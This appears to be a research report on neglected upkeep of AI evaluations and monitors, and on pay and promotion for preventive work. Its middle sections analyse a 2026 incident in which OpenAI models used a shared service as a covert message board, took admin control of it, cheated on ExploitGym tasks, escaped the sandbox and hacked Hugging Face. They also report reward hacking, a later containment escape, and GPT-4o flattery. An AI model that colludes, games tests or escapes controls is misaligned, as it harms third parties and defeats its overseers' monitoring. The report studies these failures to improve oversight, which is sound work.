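Recalibration can remove many unnecessary alerts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes AI graders that check the output of an educational product. After recalibration, its output-quality graders flagged 50 test cases, down from 459. Checking educational answers is very different from detecting an AI agent's misconduct, and a drop this large is an improvement only if the remaining alerts still include the real problems.

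Alerts can also easily stop reaching the right person, as when the imaginary engineer's staged alert went to someone who had changed teams. A weekly test alert that the person on call has to acknowledge would reveal this problem before a real alert goes out. AISI has also begun stress-testing frontier AI companies' internal monitors, so people who didn't build the monitors are checking them.

### How much of the upkeep AI can do

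AI has become good at finding faults in evaluations. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI says checks this thorough were until recently too expensive or impractical at this scale.

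The agents and the engineers differed most over tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. These faults make a model look better than it is, and developers have the least reason to look for them.

The engineers also reviewed only the suspicious tasks, not the other 445, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. Wang and colleagues give a rough idea from another benchmark, where their agent fully identified 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had found independently. People therefore need to check a random sample of the tasks that AI passes as sound, as well as the ones it flags.

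Experts also still have to settle doubtful cases, as *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) acknowledges about its own auditing system. A model that audits the tests it will later take may misread an instruction the same way both times. Using a model from another developer would help, though models trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

AI can fix faults as well as find them. Inspect Evals provides instructions for AI agents to bring evaluations up to standard. An agent with medium confidence in a change makes it and records its doubts for a person to read, while an agent with low confidence records its questions and leaves the item undone. This saves people's time only if the agent's confidence is well founded, because an agent that is confident in a wrong change will make it without leaving a note.

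The evidence is weaker for using AI to generate tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks made entirely by AI were less saturated, but those benchmarks were also newer. OpenAI still wants experienced developers to write the next coding benchmarks. For alerts, OpenAI already uses a model to decide which sessions a person should see. A developer needs to know how many real violations such a model dismisses, and can estimate this only by having people review some of the dismissed sessions.

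### Whether cheaper upkeep relieves neglect

If AI halves the upkeep each evaluation needs, a team could use the time saved to catch up or to build more evaluations. In an invented example, a team has 600 working hours a month. A new evaluation takes 100 hours to build, needs five hours of upkeep a month and lasts 20 months. AI then cuts building time to 10 hours and monthly upkeep to 2.5. The table shows where the team would end up under different policies.

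| Policy | New evaluations a month | Evaluations in use | Upkeep needed (hours a month) | Hours available for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| With AI, same number of evaluations | 3 | 60 | 150 | 570 |
| With AI, as many as the team can maintain | 10 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| With AI, half of all hours still spent on building | 30 | 600 | 1,500 | 300 |

A team that kept spending half its time on building evaluations would fall behind on upkeep in the third month. Eventually it would have time for only a fifth of the upkeep it needed, even though each evaluation needed half as much as before. The danger arises when AI speeds up building more than upkeep, which seems likely where upkeep depends on human judgement.

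The few real cases are consistent with this. Anthropic kept adding vetting tools, but they still fell behind its production of training environments. As Inspect Evals gained users and contributors, it had more changes to review, and it has since tightened its rules. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only approved contributors can now submit code, and everyone else is asked to report problems with logs that demonstrate them.

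A limit on the number of evaluations per maintainer would have a similar effect inside a developer, because a team at its limit would have to retire an old evaluation before adding a new one. It would also make people decide which evaluations they use. A monitoring team can't limit its work this way, since every new product needs coverage and other teams decide how many products to launch. It needs either a say in those launches or staff and computing power that grow with the number of products.

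## What AI developers' own incident reports show

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover. OpenAI has since published the dates on which its staff noticed something wrong and what they did each time, so outsiders can follow the incident decision by decision.

### The decisions before the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off some safeguards and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. An internal research model that the company never intended to release took most of the actions that followed.

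Weeks earlier, during training in late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service to trade messages with other agents. The team also saw models reach the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team did with this knowledge.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice.

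A week later, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and it went down. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked, and reported a flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

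The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or its significance, even though colleagues had seen it in late May and again on 27 June. The models were back online by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about activity on the company's own systems, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They connected the two incidents on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended.

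Of all these decisions, the restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend. By then, different people at OpenAI knew that models had reached the internet in May, passed messages in June and taken over an internal service by July. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off for more than two days. The July responders removed several causes of the outage, which is more than most of the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study did, but they repaired the software and restarted the models without changing how the models tended to behave.

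This looks more like lost information than normalization of deviance, in which people knowingly accept deviations. The advice of 27 June comes closer to that, but models are supposed to hack in a cybersecurity test, so responders can take an alert about hacking as a sign that the test is working. If the on-call staff reasoned this way, a clear rule about when to stop would have helped them more than another alert.

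IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, also emphasises the missed warnings. OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have".

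### What the monitors covered

According to the technical report, OpenAI's reasoning monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, focused on the coding agents that staff use, not on research workloads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the monitors also covered frontier training runs, because the company considered those runs and internal coding agents its riskiest work. The monitors did not run on the evaluations in the incident.

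OpenAI had invested in monitoring before July, but it had ranked its workloads by risk and left out an evaluation in which models practised hacking with safeguards off.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident may have been an easy test, because OpenAI had used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. Someone also has to act on a page. The alert of 27 June reached responders two weeks before the break-in, but the run continued.

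OpenAI also ran these evaluations without some of the protections it used for customers. In later tests, its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Some of these protections would have interfered with measuring the models' full ability, but monitoring the models without intervening would not have.

The evaluation itself needed maintenance. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked after the incident and found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

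OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a newer model, Astra, solved some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks honestly, so deleting all the unsolved tasks would have removed some that were solvable. It would have been better to find out which tasks had a solution and give agents an acceptable way to stop when they were stuck. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying broken tasks or asking for clarification.

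Faults in training environments contributed too. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one case, an agent copied a reference answer it was not supposed to see. More complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks but that the scale of training makes it hard to catch them all. Anthropic's reviewers were looking for the same kind of fault during the freeze in April.

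### What OpenAI paid for afterwards

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

OpenAI made reasoning monitors mandatory for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power this work uses. A team with a fixed supply of computing power would have to cut the work by about a sixth to make room for the monitoring.

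Other fixes took fewer resources. OpenAI introduced round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts and began writing down who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Under its 30-minute rule, staff who want to continue a run must show that a severe alert is false, which reverses the burden of proof that the *Challenger* engineers faced.

Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June might have decided differently if the new system had classed the alert as severe, because they had explained the activity but hadn't shown that the alert was false. A company could have adopted the same rule before July with little disruption beyond some interrupted evaluations.

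OpenAI spent heavily on prevention only after harm occurred, much as the US government spent more on disaster relief than on preparedness. But a company that valued prevention properly would also spend more after learning that its models were more dangerous than it had thought.

### How much was in place by December 2026

On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the security upgrades made after July as insufficient.

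OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

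By December, OpenAI had built much of what it had promised in August. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by human responders. The company tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current traffic for misconduct. It also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model has tools. This takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

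In August OpenAI was still developing a way to stop evaluations quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system it later built, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails. On 10 November the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the system covered all research workloads for frontier models and that OpenAI was extending it to other research.

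OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

The safety documentation took longer. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this at the time. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration.

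These sources are mostly OpenAI's descriptions of its own systems, so they are better evidence of what the company built than of how well it works. A 35-second stop helps only if someone uses it, so the share of severe alerts that led staff to pause a run would be a better measure of the fix.

Monitors could also become less effective as models improve. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring, which examines activity inside the model, may partly compensate. But the company will have to keep checking whether the monitors it paid for in August still work on each new model.

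### The outside investigation

OpenAI also gave two outside organisations access to evidence about the incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises that analysis. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI.

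Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. An alert sent the next morning would have been too late to prevent that, which supports OpenAI's decision to page people at night.

The investigation reveals much less about OpenAI's own conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of events from 7 to 13 July only. The agreement also limited the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, excluding the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. Greenblatt adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

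The late May sighting and the 27 June advice both came before that week. The restart happened during it, but the investigators were studying the agents, not the people who restarted them. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the decisions that matter most to a study of incentives.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. That matters because the same timeline entry can have different causes. The on-call staff may have feared the consequences of delaying an evaluation, or they may have seen no danger.

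### Who noticed problems in other incidents

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI reported the following month that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive flattery and went ahead with the release.

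OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release and finished about a day later. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had yet turned that work into a test that could block a release. Writing such a test would probably have cost far less than withdrawing an update to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

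This case fits the theory about measurable tasks better than the Hugging Face incident does. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the unease of a few experienced people. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even without a clear measurement.

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and users noticed before Anthropic's tests detected the problem. One fault, which sent requests to the wrong type of server, began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

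Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The company responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems customers use. In this case Anthropic had a commercial reason to pay for better upkeep, because it would have improved the product as well as its safety, but the fault still lasted a month.

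In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic had not checked the test environments, which the spring's security work had not covered. The sandbox checks it now asks of outside testers are a small burden compared with a month-long freeze. In its letter, Representative Casar's office asks, among other questions, whether anyone had warned the company.

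Both OpenAI and Anthropic had thus strengthened safeguards in other parts of the company while leaving a gap around evaluations. One possible reason is that evaluations aren't a product, so no customer complains and no product manager asks for better protection. But developers also deliberately remove safeguards for these tests and give models difficult, dangerous tasks, so incidents would be more likely in evaluations even at a company that rewarded prevention well.

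### Hindsight and selection

After an accident, people tend to overestimate how clearly the warnings pointed to it. The 27 June alert stands out now because we know what happened two weeks later.

Suppose OpenAI's responders see 40 equally worrying alerts in a quarter and only one comes before a break-in. An investigator who reads about that one will think they were careless, but they had to make the same decision 40 times. Pausing each run for a day would take up 40 days of evaluation time. The actual break-in set OpenAI back two weeks in training its latest models and delayed its largest run for longer. Losing a day of one evaluation probably matters much less than losing a day of that training, so pausing every time would still have been worthwhile. But nobody knew on 27 June how much damage a break-in would do, and the real number of similar alerts could be much higher than 40.

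This objection applies less to what the team saw in late May. Models were reaching the internet when they were not allowed to, which broke the rules whether or not anything worse followed.

Developers also write reports about failures far more often than about checks that worked. Every incident described here involved a missing or inadequate check, but we would see the same pattern whether developers skipped half their checks or one in a thousand.

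OpenAI took a step towards a broader record in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework that sets out which cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour the company will disclose. It published the framework with six reports covering the previous six months. To estimate how often warnings go unheeded, outsiders would also need to know how many warnings staff acted on.

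### Work that developers stopped in time

Developers have also given up speed or revenue before anything went badly wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. A senior product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

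The following month, OpenAI disclosed problems with a model that its staff were using. It had withdrawn the model for more testing, although this slowed its research. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who saw the withdrawal of such a popular model as a good sign for safety.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because early tests suggested it could carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but that incident probably made OpenAI more cautious. OpenAI later confirmed the assessment and said it had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened safeguards. Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training at the time, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

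These decisions are evidence that developers sometimes put prevention first. But each concerned a particular model, and senior people could explain it to the public or to staff. Nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed if an engineer had extended a monitor to ExploitGym in April. A company can be careful about releasing models and still neglect routine monitoring coverage, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's freeze on its training environments is better evidence that a developer will accept less output in order to do maintenance.

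### Poor forecasts or poor incentives

A check may be missing simply because people underestimated what models could do. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It had tested the sandbox, and the models got past it by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. Until April 2026, no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended cyber range. Someone planning OpenAI's monitoring early that year could reasonably have given evaluations lower priority than coding agents with access to real systems.

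This explanation fits the decision to leave evaluations unmonitored well, but it fits what happened after late May less well. By then, staff had seen models break the rules and no longer needed to predict that they could. Staff needed to report this to the people in charge of incident response, and someone needed the authority and willingness to stop a run. Neither required new technology or much money.

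Poor incentives could explain why those steps did not happen. An engineer who stops an evaluation immediately delays her colleagues and may have to justify herself if nothing was wrong, whereas she will usually be fine if she lets it continue. But a poorly designed reporting system could produce the same result even if OpenAI rewarded caution well. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules for escalation and for who decides, which suggests that it found faults in the system. We can't tell from these remedies whether staff also expected speaking up or stopping work to hurt them.

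A forecast that evaluations are low-risk can become wrong within months, so someone also needs time to revise it. If that work earns no credit, poor incentives can cause a failure that looks like an honest mistake about model capability.

OpenAI's internal messages and planning documents from before July could help separate these explanations. If someone had asked to extend the monitors to evaluations and a manager had refused because of the cost or a deadline, that would be strong evidence of undervaluation. If the request had been waiting behind work that staff honestly considered riskier, a poor forecast would be the better explanation. If nobody had asked, OpenAI would need to find out whether checking for such gaps was anyone's job.

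## Promotion and pay for preventive work

If checking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring was nobody's job before July 2026, nobody there could have earned a promotion by doing it well. Sociologists call tasks like this "invisible work", meaning necessary work that isn't counted in records, reviews or rewards.

### How work becomes invisible

Kaplan Daniels (1987) argued in *Invisible Work* that people mostly recognise an activity as work when someone has to do it to get paid. They therefore overlook housework, volunteering and much of the effort that keeps institutions going. Scholars have since applied the term "invisible work" to so many kinds of labour that they no longer agree on what it means, according to the review *Mechanisms of invisibility*. Kaplan Daniels's account only partly fits engineers at AI developers, because they are very well paid, but they may not get credit for some of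 the hours they are paid for.

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people judge work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs. At a software company, the usual indicators are new code and launches. An engineer who deletes a shared password has changed the state of affairs, but she has no new code or launch to show a reviewer.

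Invisible work is also easy to cut. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi and Engeström, 1998) describes the end of Apple's corporate library, which some considered the best of its kind. In September 1997 its head showed a senior executive around, hoping to save it from budget cuts. The executive remarked that the engineers should already know all this. The library closed, partly because the people who controlled the money couldn't see what the librarians did.

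The obvious way to get preventive work recognised is to write it down, and nurses have tried this. Hospitals used to throw away nurses' notes before any other part of a patient's record, and they often hid the cost of nursing in the price of the room. A group in Iowa responded with a catalogue of 336 things nurses do, from giving pain relief to helping patients cough. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, explains that the group did this because nobody can evaluate or reward work that is missing from an organisation's information systems. The paper also warns that once a hospital has a list of tasks, it can give the ones that look unskilled to lower-paid staff. To protect nurses from this, the Iowa group named each activity but left the steps inside it vague.

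Star and Strauss had warned of the same trade-off. Visibility can bring legitimacy, but also surveillance and a rigid idea of the job. Snider (2020), in *Making Information Infrastructure Work (In)visible As University Campuses Reopen*, quotes the warning and applies it to the people who maintain a university's networks. One of them, Carl, kept careful records of his repairs, which his colleagues wanted to use to ask for more money. The university kept installing connected devices without paying for their upkeep, and the work fell under "other duties as assigned". The same records could let managers watch Carl more closely. Snider studied one university early in the pandemic and describes this as a risk, not as a harm that had already occurred.

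Managers of a monitoring team could easily make the mistake of counting alerts closed per hour, which would lead reviewers to close alerts faster and read them less carefully. It would be safer to record what the team can now detect, without tracking how fast reviewers work.

### Who says yes to the thankless task

Some tasks help everyone in a group except the person who does them. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, studied who ends up doing them. In their survey of 48 academics at Carnegie Mellon University, about 90% ranked research papers and conference talks above committee work as a route to promotion. When another university emailed 3,271 academics asking for committee volunteers, only 3.7% agreed (7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men).

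The women might have liked committees more, so the researchers ran a laboratory game in which that preference could not matter. Students in groups of three had two minutes in which any one of them could press a button. If nobody pressed it, each student earned $1. If someone did, that person earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each. Groups found a volunteer 84% of the time, usually in the last two seconds. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

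The gap vanished in sessions with only men or only women. Both sexes volunteered about 2.7 times, and all-male groups found a volunteer as often as all-female ones. Men evidently held back when they expected a woman to volunteer. In a further experiment, a fourth student saw photographs of the group and asked one member to volunteer. In mixed groups, each woman had a 39% chance of being asked and each man 27%. Asking also worked, since 65.5% of the students asked volunteered, compared with 14% of the others.

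The participants were mostly first- and second-year students pressing a button, and the experiments did not follow anyone's career. But the results are a good reason for managers to stop asking for volunteers to fix the broken evaluation. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* recommends assigning such tasks and crediting them in annual reviews. Rotation suits note-taking better than monitoring, where a newcomer may need months to learn what a normal alert looks like, so credit matters more than rotation for skilled maintenance.

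### What AI staff report

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI for uses such as health care and road safety. It describes "data cascades", in which a neglected fault in the data causes a series of problems later. For example, a model trained on clean images of eyes could fail in a clinic because of specks of dust. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

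Interviewees said that work on models led to publications and jobs, whereas nobody could easily track or reward improvements to data. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. By then the person who skipped the data work would have had several performance reviews, and perhaps a promotion, without the fault counting against them.

Sambasivan and colleagues couldn't determine how much of this neglect came from poor rewards, because they had no comparison group of teams that rewarded data work well. Interviewees also blamed poor training, scarce data and clients who had unrealistic expectations of AI.

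*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to preventive safety work. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former staff of responsible-AI programmes at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and other industry events. These staff tried to get product teams to find and fix harms such as racial bias before launch. Colleagues were usually friendly and agreed that the work mattered, but then said they had to get to launch.

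Company-wide targets made this worse. One interviewee, Dave, said that however much people wanted to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". An intern had to find evidence that slowing down a platform would cost the company less than the harm it prevented, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

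Ali and colleagues conclude that people risk their promotions when they spend time on ethics concerns that might delay a product. One interviewee, Dave, left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch and had no protection if he did. Many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may lean towards people who had a grievance or felt safe enough to talk. Ethics reviews are also more contested than upkeep. Everyone agrees that an alert should reach the person on call, but engineers who asked ethics staff what score would count as fair often got no clear answer.

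Some of the interviewees got around the problem by never mentioning ethics and offering to help make a better product. An evaluation maintainer can often do the same, but this approach won't help much with a security repair that no customer will notice.

### Glue work and the promotion ladder

Software engineers use the term "glue work" for tasks such as training new colleagues and noticing what everyone else has dropped (Reilly, 2020, *Optimizing the 'glue work' in your team*). Reilly's talk follows an imaginary engineer, based on many real ones, who introduces testing standards, fixes misunderstandings between teams and gets glowing reviews for two years. When she applies for promotion, the committee tells her that she has made no real technical contribution and might prefer project management.

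An engineer can get glowing reviews and still be refused promotion. Rebecca Murphey, who writes about engineering careers, says a manager can use glue work to justify a good annual rating, but a promotion depends on whether the engineer meets the written expectations for the next level. Goedecke, in *Glue work considered harmful*, says companies also overlook engineers who do glue work when awarding bonuses, favouring those who delivered new features. These are practitioners' opinions, not surveys, though they match what Ali and colleagues heard.

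A hypothetical case shows how ordinary criteria produce this result. A committee at an AI developer scores candidates from 0 to 4 on each of novelty, scope and launch, and promotes anyone with at least 8 points in total. One candidate created a benchmark, and the other repaired an old evaluation in which 18% of the tasks had become impossible.

| Criterion | Author of a new benchmark | Maintainer of an old evaluation |
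|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4 (nobody had tested this before) | 1 (the test already existed) |
| Scope | 4 (three teams adopted it) | 2 (three teams use it, but they already did) |
| Launch | 3 (a paper and a blog post) | 0 (nothing to announce) |
| Total | 11 | 3 |

Before the repair, a model that could do 60% of the sound tasks scored 49%, because it failed all the impossible ones. After the repair it scored 60%. The company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 55% or more, so the maintainer stopped it from releasing this one with too little protection. The committee's criteria don't cover that contribution.

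Adding a fourth criterion for upkeep would not be enough. Even with full marks on it, she would have 7 points out of 16, well short of the two-thirds standard. Redefining the existing criteria would help more. If scope meant how many people rely on the work now, she would get 4 points for it. If the committee also replaced "launch" with "what would have gone differently without this work", she would get another 4, for a total of 9. The benchmark's author might drop to 10, since no decision has depended on the new test yet. Both would be promoted, which seems right.

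Reilly advises an engineer who can't change the promotion criteria to ask her manager directly whether glue work will count, get a job title that makes it look like leadership, and save documents that prove what she did. If the committee still refuses to promote her, Reilly suggests she stop doing glue work until it does, even if important things get dropped. This is sensible career advice, but at an AI developer, following it could leave a monitor broken for six months.

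### Security in every review at Microsoft

Microsoft has tried to change these incentives company-wide. It began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after a run of serious intrusions, and expanded it in 2024 when a US government review board called its security culture inadequate. Every employee now has a "Security Core Priority" tied to their performance review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) adds that senior leaders review progress every two weeks and the board every quarter.

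Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. That year the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would have received otherwise. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, so the reduction was about 7% of the total.

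Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports a lot of unglamorous work. Staff removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. Phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations, and more than 99% of full-time employees completed the required security training. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their targets, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress.

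This is encouraging, because deleting an unused application is very similar to deleting the shared password. A large company can get people to do preventive work in bulk and can publish the results. It's much harder to tell how much the performance reviews contributed, because Microsoft changed its rules, tools, budgets and reporting lines in the same period, and its engineering defaults now stop some mistakes regardless of how bonuses are set. The 1.4 million figure also doesn't show how many of the applications were dangerous.

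Serious attacks also continued. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an initial fix hadn't fully repaired. A single incident, or a year without one, is too little evidence to tell whether the initiative worked. Better evidence about the reviews would be how many people's ratings or promotions changed because of their security work. If nearly everyone passes, the Security Core Priority is probably a formality.

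### Bonuses after a disaster

BP briefly went further. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced that safety would be the only criterion for performance bonuses in the last quarter of that year. The company judged businesses partly on their progress in reducing risk, not just on accidents.

Three months is too short to learn whether a bonus for preventive work was effective, because most quarters pass without a catastrophe anyway. A temporary bonus can reward repairs that someone can inspect before it ends, but it does little to keep people doing maintenance afterward.

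Boeing made a longer-lasting change after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of its annual bonuses. In its commercial aircraft division, the company raised the weight of safety and quality to 60%. In its other divisions, financial results still counted for 75%, but safety and quality determined the rest. This fits the multitask model, which implies that employers should weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure, although promotion could still depend on delivering aircraft.

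Boeing also said that employees' reports through its internal safety channel rose by more than 500% in January and February 2024 compared with the year before. Boeing didn't announce the new bonus formula until March, so the accident and the attention that followed are the more likely explanation. Anyone who later credits the bonus with a rise in reporting will have to allow for the earlier increase.

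### Why low incident counts make a bad bonus

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, also paid safety bonuses for 2010. In its annual statement to shareholders, it called the year its best ever for safety, citing improved measures of injury rates and severity. Nine of the 11 people who died worked for Transocean. After a public outcry, executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

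Nobody had to hide anything for that to happen, since the formula gave too little weight to a rare disaster. Bonuses for low incident counts also give people a reason not to report incidents. Suppose two monitoring teams each have ten incidents in a year, and one reports nine while the other reports three. The bonus goes to the second team, and the first team learns that it could have earned the bonus by reporting fewer.

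Companies often under-report injuries. *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) checked the injury records of 38 construction companies against medical claims from the same site. The records were less reliable at companies with a poor safety climate, which had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at companies with a good one.

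It is less certain that bonuses cause underreporting. The US Government Accountability Office found very little research on the question in a 2012 review. Experts it consulted thought that rewarding low injury rates discouraged workers from reporting injuries, but the two studies that had tested this found no effect. Workers also don't report injuries because they fear reprisals or think a small injury is part of the job, and removing a bonus won't change those reasons.

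The objection seems stronger for AI developers than this mixed evidence suggests. A construction worker who breaks an arm will probably see a doctor, which leaves a record outside the company. When a model misbehaves in a test, the only record may be in a log that the responsible team controls.

A developer can instead pay for upkeep that someone else has verified and for problems that staff report early. To verify a monitor's upkeep, a tester from another team might send a staged violation through it and check that the violation reaches a responder. An early report might describe a weakness that no one has exploited yet, including one in the reporter's own system. Staff can do both kinds of work regardless of how many incidents occur that year.

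People can game these rewards too. Engineers may split one defect into five reports, or leave a fault in place to discover it later. A developer can limit this by crediting a confirmed report once and weighting it by how much harm the weakness could have done, rather than paying a fixed price per report. It also has to make sure someone fixes the problems, because an engineer who wins a prize for a warning and then sees nobody act on it will probably not report another.

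### What the rank and pay of risk officers predict

Apart from any bonus, colleagues can also see from a salary how much an employer thinks someone matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used this idea to build an index of the strength of risk management at large US banks. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether that officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

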